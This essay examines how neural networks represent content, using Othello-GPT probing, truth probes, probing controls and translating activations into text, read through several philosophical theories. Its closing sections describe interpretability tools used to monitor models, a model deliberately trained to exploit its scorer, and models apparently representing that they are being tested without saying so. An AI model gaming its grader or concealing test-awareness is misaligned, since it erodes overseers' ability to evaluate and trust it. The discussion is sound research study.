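The best-studied case is a network that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns to place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black plays C5, the disc on D5 turns black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6, because each move traps a black disc between the new disc and the white one on E4.

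Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own symbol, and the model was trained to predict the next symbol in a game. They never gave it the rules or told it which squares were adjacent. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

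They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe is a small network with a hidden layer. As a control, they trained probes on a version of Othello-GPT with random weights.

| Probe | Errors with random weights | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|
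| Linear, layer 3 | 27.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear, layer 7 | 26.2% | 1.7% |

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose one disc and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. For 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

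The nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

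| Whose turn | Colour of the disc | Network's code |
|---|---|---|
| Black's | Black | Mine |
| Black's | White | Yours |
| White's | Black | Yours |
| White's | White | Mine |

The table shows why the earlier linear probes failed. To get from the code to the colour, a probe has to reverse its reading every turn. A nonlinear probe can do this, but a linear probe can't because it only adds up weighted activations. The linear probes still got most squares right, presumably because whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is.

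The new labels also made the interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square, and the predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors. But from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it represented the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board representation still worked in these late positions, so the network may use that representation together with some shortcut.

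*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes individual neurons in the network by the arrangements of discs that activate them. The neurons for the trapping rule are mostly in layers 5 and 6. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move breaks the rule about empty squares, trapping or turns. They have not yet tested whether the network uses this information. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1 per cent at move 58.

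Other results suggest that the board matters less to these networks than the probes imply. According to work by Vafa and colleagues that Cao and colleagues describe, a version of Othello-GPT trained on human championship games doesn't treat the same board as the same state. It predicts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same position. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that networks that nearly always make legal moves didn't generalise according to the board when trained further on small new tasks. The first finding limits what we can say about the championship version in particular, which had far fewer games to learn from. The second is compatible with the board guiding predictions in the original task, but it means the networks can't use information about the board for just any purpose, as a person could.

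### What the Othello states are about

Suppose Black has opened with C5 and it is White's turn. A state that we can call T is the one that the linear probe classifies as "D5: yours". T goes with several conditions at once:

| Possible content of T | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| *The opponent has a disc on D5* | Late in the game, the network sometimes finds the legal moves before it has the whole board |
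| *D5 is black* | When it is Black's turn, the same state goes with a white disc |
| *The only move so far was C5* | Many other lists of moves also leave an opponent's disc on D5 |
| *C6 is a legal move* | In other positions, an opponent's disc on D5 makes different moves legal |

A more general content about the history is harder to exclude, because in every real game *the moves so far have left an opponent's disc on D5* is true exactly when there is an opponent's disc on D5. The impossible boards help to exclude it. Every combination of the 64 states describes a board, but many combinations describe no history that could have happened, and the network's predictions fit the board just as well in those cases.

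Dretske would first ask whether T indicates the disc. A list of moves completely determines the board, so the probability could be 1 here. But a probe with 99.6 per cent accuracy on individual squares would get all 64 right only about 77 per cent of the time if its errors were independent, so Dretske would have to attribute the remaining errors to the probe or to poor channel conditions. He would have a good reason to say that T represents the board rather than the history of moves, because the disc explains why so many different lists of moves produce T, just as the rattlesnake explained the sights, sounds and smells that produced one state in the kangaroo rat. Training presumably gave T its influence because T indicated the disc, but probing and editing the finished network can't confirm that.

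On Millikan's theory, the consumers are the later layers, which turn states like T into predictions. Predicting C6 succeeded in training because C6 was legal, and C6 was legal because White could trap the disc on D5. The correspondence that explains the success is therefore between T and the disc. It is less clear what this disc is, because a program generated the 20 million games without physical discs. The program presumably had to keep a record of each position to choose legal moves. T might be about that record, or about the position that the rules assign to the moves, and nothing in training favors one interpretation over the other.

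Dennett would probably attribute very little to the network as a whole. Researchers decided which symbol stands for which square, a convention that *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls a bridge principle. Any other game with the same structure would have provided the same training, just as the thermostat could have controlled a water tank, so the network can at most have beliefs about something with the structure of Othello. But describing parts of the network in terms of the board passes Dennett's test, because it lets us predict the effect of editing a square without listing thousands of numbers. This description works less well for the championship version, since predictions based on the board fail when two openings lead to the same position.

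Egan would put the three-way code, the directions that carry it and their effects in the theory proper. She would treat the claim that the code is about discs as a gloss that suits researchers who want to explain how the network finds legal moves. She could also treat the change from "black or white" to "mine or yours" as a discovery about vehicles, because it shows which activations have the same effects. But the two teams had much the same purpose, and "black or white" was a convenient label for it. The experiments showed that "mine or yours" fits the network better. So researchers' purposes may decide whether the states are about discs or about an abstract game, but they settle less here than they did for the frog.

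### Looking for beliefs with truth probes

Anyone can work out an Othello board from the moves, so researchers know which board a model should represent. They would also like to find the internal state a language model uses to represent a statement as true, because they could then check whether the model believes what it writes.

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to look for such a state without telling the probe which statements are true. They paired each statement with its opposite and searched for a direction that gives the two statements probabilities p₁ and p₂ with a low value of:

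(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell instead trained a small network on activations for statements labelled "true" or "false". It classified other statements correctly 71 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the language model.

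Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, probes that had learned from positive statements did badly on statements containing "not". In 2024, Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation. They found two relevant directions in the activations, one that follows truth and another that follows truth for positive statements but reverses for negative ones. With made-up numbers, the problem looks like this:

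| Statement | True? | First direction | Second direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows give no basis for choosing between the two directions, so a probe trained only on them could use either one or their sum. The sum classifies every positive statement correctly but cannot separate true negative statements from false ones. The second direction alone gets every negative statement wrong. It is also positive whenever the sentence mentions a city and its own country, so it could be interpreted as representing that pairing instead. Training on both kinds of statement solves this particular problem, and Bürger and colleagues' probe distinguished true from false statements with 94 per cent accuracy.

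Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask more generally what a state would have to be like to count as a belief. They propose four standards:

- Accuracy: on subjects the model knows about, the state should mostly be right.
- Coherence: if the state gives "it is raining" a probability of 0.8, it should give "it is not raining" about 0.2.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state should work for geography, chemistry and every other subject.
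- Use: what the model does should depend on the state.

Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy requirement with Harding's first test and their use requirement with the second. They find the third test redundant for their purposes, presumably because any state that researchers can score for accuracy can be inaccurate. Use is harder to check for beliefs than for grammar. We know what a network should do with the information that a subject is plural. What it should do with the information that a statement is true depends on whether it is answering a question, writing a novel or playing a villain. If it is answering questions, its answers should get worse when researchers make the state less accurate.

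These standards are close to those of Dennett, who also expects beliefs to be mostly true and to fit together rationally. Unlike his, they apply to a state inside the model. None of the four concerns the state's history, so on Dretske's and Millikan's theories a state could meet them all and still lack the content *this is true*.

### Truth or common opinion

The state K, which occurs for statements that a model's training texts usually endorse, could do well on all four standards. If common opinion is right about 970 of the 1,000 statements in a test, a probe that tracks common opinion perfectly will score 97 per cent. Common opinion is also fairly coherent and covers every subject, and a model that relied on K would give worse answers if researchers interfered with that state. To distinguish K from a state that tracks truth, researchers have to look at the 30 statements about which common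 opinion is wrong.

Burns and colleagues' method is especially vulnerable to this problem, because any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair satisfies their formula. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, and the method sometimes picked out Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

Even a probe that classified popular myths as false might be tracking what careful sources write. The state it reads could still represent truth, since most people's beliefs about enriched uranium also come from what others have written. We treat those beliefs as being about uranium partly because people give them up when they learn their sources were wrong. A similar test for a model would be to tell it that the sources on some subject were forged. If the state changed, and the model's answers changed with it, Dennett would have good reason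 to say that the model had a belief about the subject and not just about the texts. Dretske and Millikan would still need to know whether training had reinforced the state because it matched the facts or because it matched the texts. Egan would let the choice between these contents depend on the probe's purpose, such as catching lies, which requires knowing what the model takes to be true.

Recent results are a reason for caution about these representations. Haller and colleagues (2025) found that true and false statements become harder to separate in a model's activations as the wording becomes less like the model's training text. A belief that it is raining shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the news, so this counts against the model's having beliefs about many of the statements on which probes succeed. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares four well-known claims, including one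 about truth, with what someone could predict from the input text alone. Some of the claims hold up, while the text largely explains others. The claim about Othello is strongest when the labels are "mine" and "yours".

### Probes and mappings that succeed too easily

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word a label at random, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "table" always a 3, and trained probes to predict the labels from a network's activations. The network could not have represented these labels, since the researchers had just invented them. Powerful probes nevertheless predicted them nearly as well as they predicted real parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang recommended judging a probe by the difference between its scores on the real task and the control task.

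A score can also be high because the property is easy to predict without the network. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore measured what a network's activations add to a simpler baseline, such as the identity of each word. Garg adds an upper limit. The floor is the best score from simple inputs, the ceiling is the best from everything the network received, and a probe's adjusted score is:

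(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0.6 means that the network has captured a quarter of what was available if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but all of it if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.6. Garg trained networks to combine the results of several imaginary studies, and then gave them a less informative kind of data. A probe's raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The adjusted score rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower raw score was not evidence that the network's states had become worse.

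Interventions have a similar problem. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers often swap intermediate results between two inputs. For example, an algorithm for (3 + 4) + 6 first finds 7. If we replace the 7 with the 2 from (1 + 1) + 5, the answer should be 8. Researchers copy the activations that supposedly carry the intermediate result from the network's run on the second sum into its run on the first, and check whether the network's output also changes to 8.

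In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any network passes this test for almost any algorithm if the mapping between them can be as complicated as we like. The idea is roughly this:

1. If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations determine the input.
2. A complicated enough mapping can therefore work out the input, and then calculate the intermediate result for itself.
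3. After a swap, the mapping can choose new activations that make the network produce whatever output the algorithm requires.
4. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, whatever it was really doing.

In one of their experiments, language models with random weights scored perfectly on a test of whether they implement an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", even though they couldn't complete the sentences. The result resembles Putnam's argument about the rock but is harder to dismiss, because the network, unlike the rock, responds to interventions as the algorithm would.

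The natural reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. Baker and colleagues give a reason for this restriction. The signal leaving the eye contains enough information to identify an object, but later parts of the brain have to do a lot of processing before they can use that information. If a linear probe can find a piece of information, later layers can use it directly. Dennett would also have reason to reject a complicated mapping, because it takes so long to describe that it saves nothing. Some networks may still carry information in ways that no linear mapping can find, so failure with a linear probe is weak evidence that a representation is absent. For example, the "black or white" probes failed on a network that turned out to track the whole board.

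Even simple mappings can have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks for every explanation that met the usual standards, and found many that fitted equally well. Suppose a network detects when exactly one of two switches is on. One unit is active when at least one switch is on, a second when both are, a third when only the first switch is, and a fourth when only the second switch is. The output combines all four. One researcher might remove the last two units, find that the network still works, and conclude that it checks for "at least one but not both". Another might remove the first two, find that it still works, and conclude that it checks for "only the first or only the second".

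In this case both explanations are true but incomplete, because the network contains both methods. This is easy to reconcile with Egan's realism about causal organisation. The harder cases are those where two algorithms fit the same units and the same training examples, as with the network that adds or multiplies, because the experiments then give no reason to prefer one algorithm over the other.

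### Translating activations into text

Probes and swaps test existing hypotheses. A newer approach translates activations into ordinary language. *LatentQA* describes a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work with nearer-term uses in safety. Lindsey reports that translation is proving practical and that Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

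*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools, which consists of two language models. The first receives an activation vector from the model under study and writes a short description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction because, according to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate.

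A description can allow accurate reconstruction and still be wrong. Suppose the first model wrote "carrot" wherever it now writes "rabbit", and vice versa, and the second model reversed the swap. The reconstructions would be just as good, but the descriptions would be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their target doesn't require a description to be readable or related to the activation's content. An earlier stage of training, in which both models learn from Claude's summaries of text, keeps the words close to their usual meanings. In some early runs without this stage, the descriptions turned into nonsense while the reconstructions improved.

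The descriptions also contain mistakes. For a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one wrongly stated that the text mentioned a particular historical source. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, and when they recur at neighbouring words. Researchers can find such mistakes by comparing the descriptions with the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model believes against the text.

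One case shows how training could help determine the right translation. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, often well before it began to answer. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated a message into English but left the answer in the original language.

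Those examples made the state useful for predicting a Russian answer. On Dretske's theory, the translation *the user's first language is Russian* is correct if the state gained its influence because it indicated the user's first language. But in the faulty examples, users whose first language was Russian, messages translated from Russian and answers in Russian presumably went together. Millikan would ask which of these explains why the mechanism that produced Russian words succeeded. The most direct explanation is that the correct answer was in Russian, so *answer in Russian* may be a better translation. The state would then be closer to an instruction than to a belief about the user.

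Dennett would count a translation as correct if it predicted the model's behaviour better than rival translations did. In one experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but added a note that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than an experiment in which they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", because the rhyme edit contained the word they wanted the model to write. The rhyme experiment also worked only about half the time.

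For Egan, a translation is a gloss, and its correctness depends partly on what people need it for. The researchers tested this kind of usefulness with a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. AI agents with access to the descriptions could identify this hidden cause without seeing the training data. That is a good reason to use the descriptions, but a description might help an investigation by pointing to the right theme, even if it gets the model's attitude to that theme wrong.

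The difference matters most when the descriptions suggest that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions in 4 per cent of a sample of ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its answers. Making the tests more realistic tended to reduce the number of such descriptions. These results are good evidence that something in the activations tracks how much a situation looks like a test. To show that the model believes it is in a test, rather than just representing the text as typical of one, researchers would need to show that the state changes the model's behaviour as that belief would.
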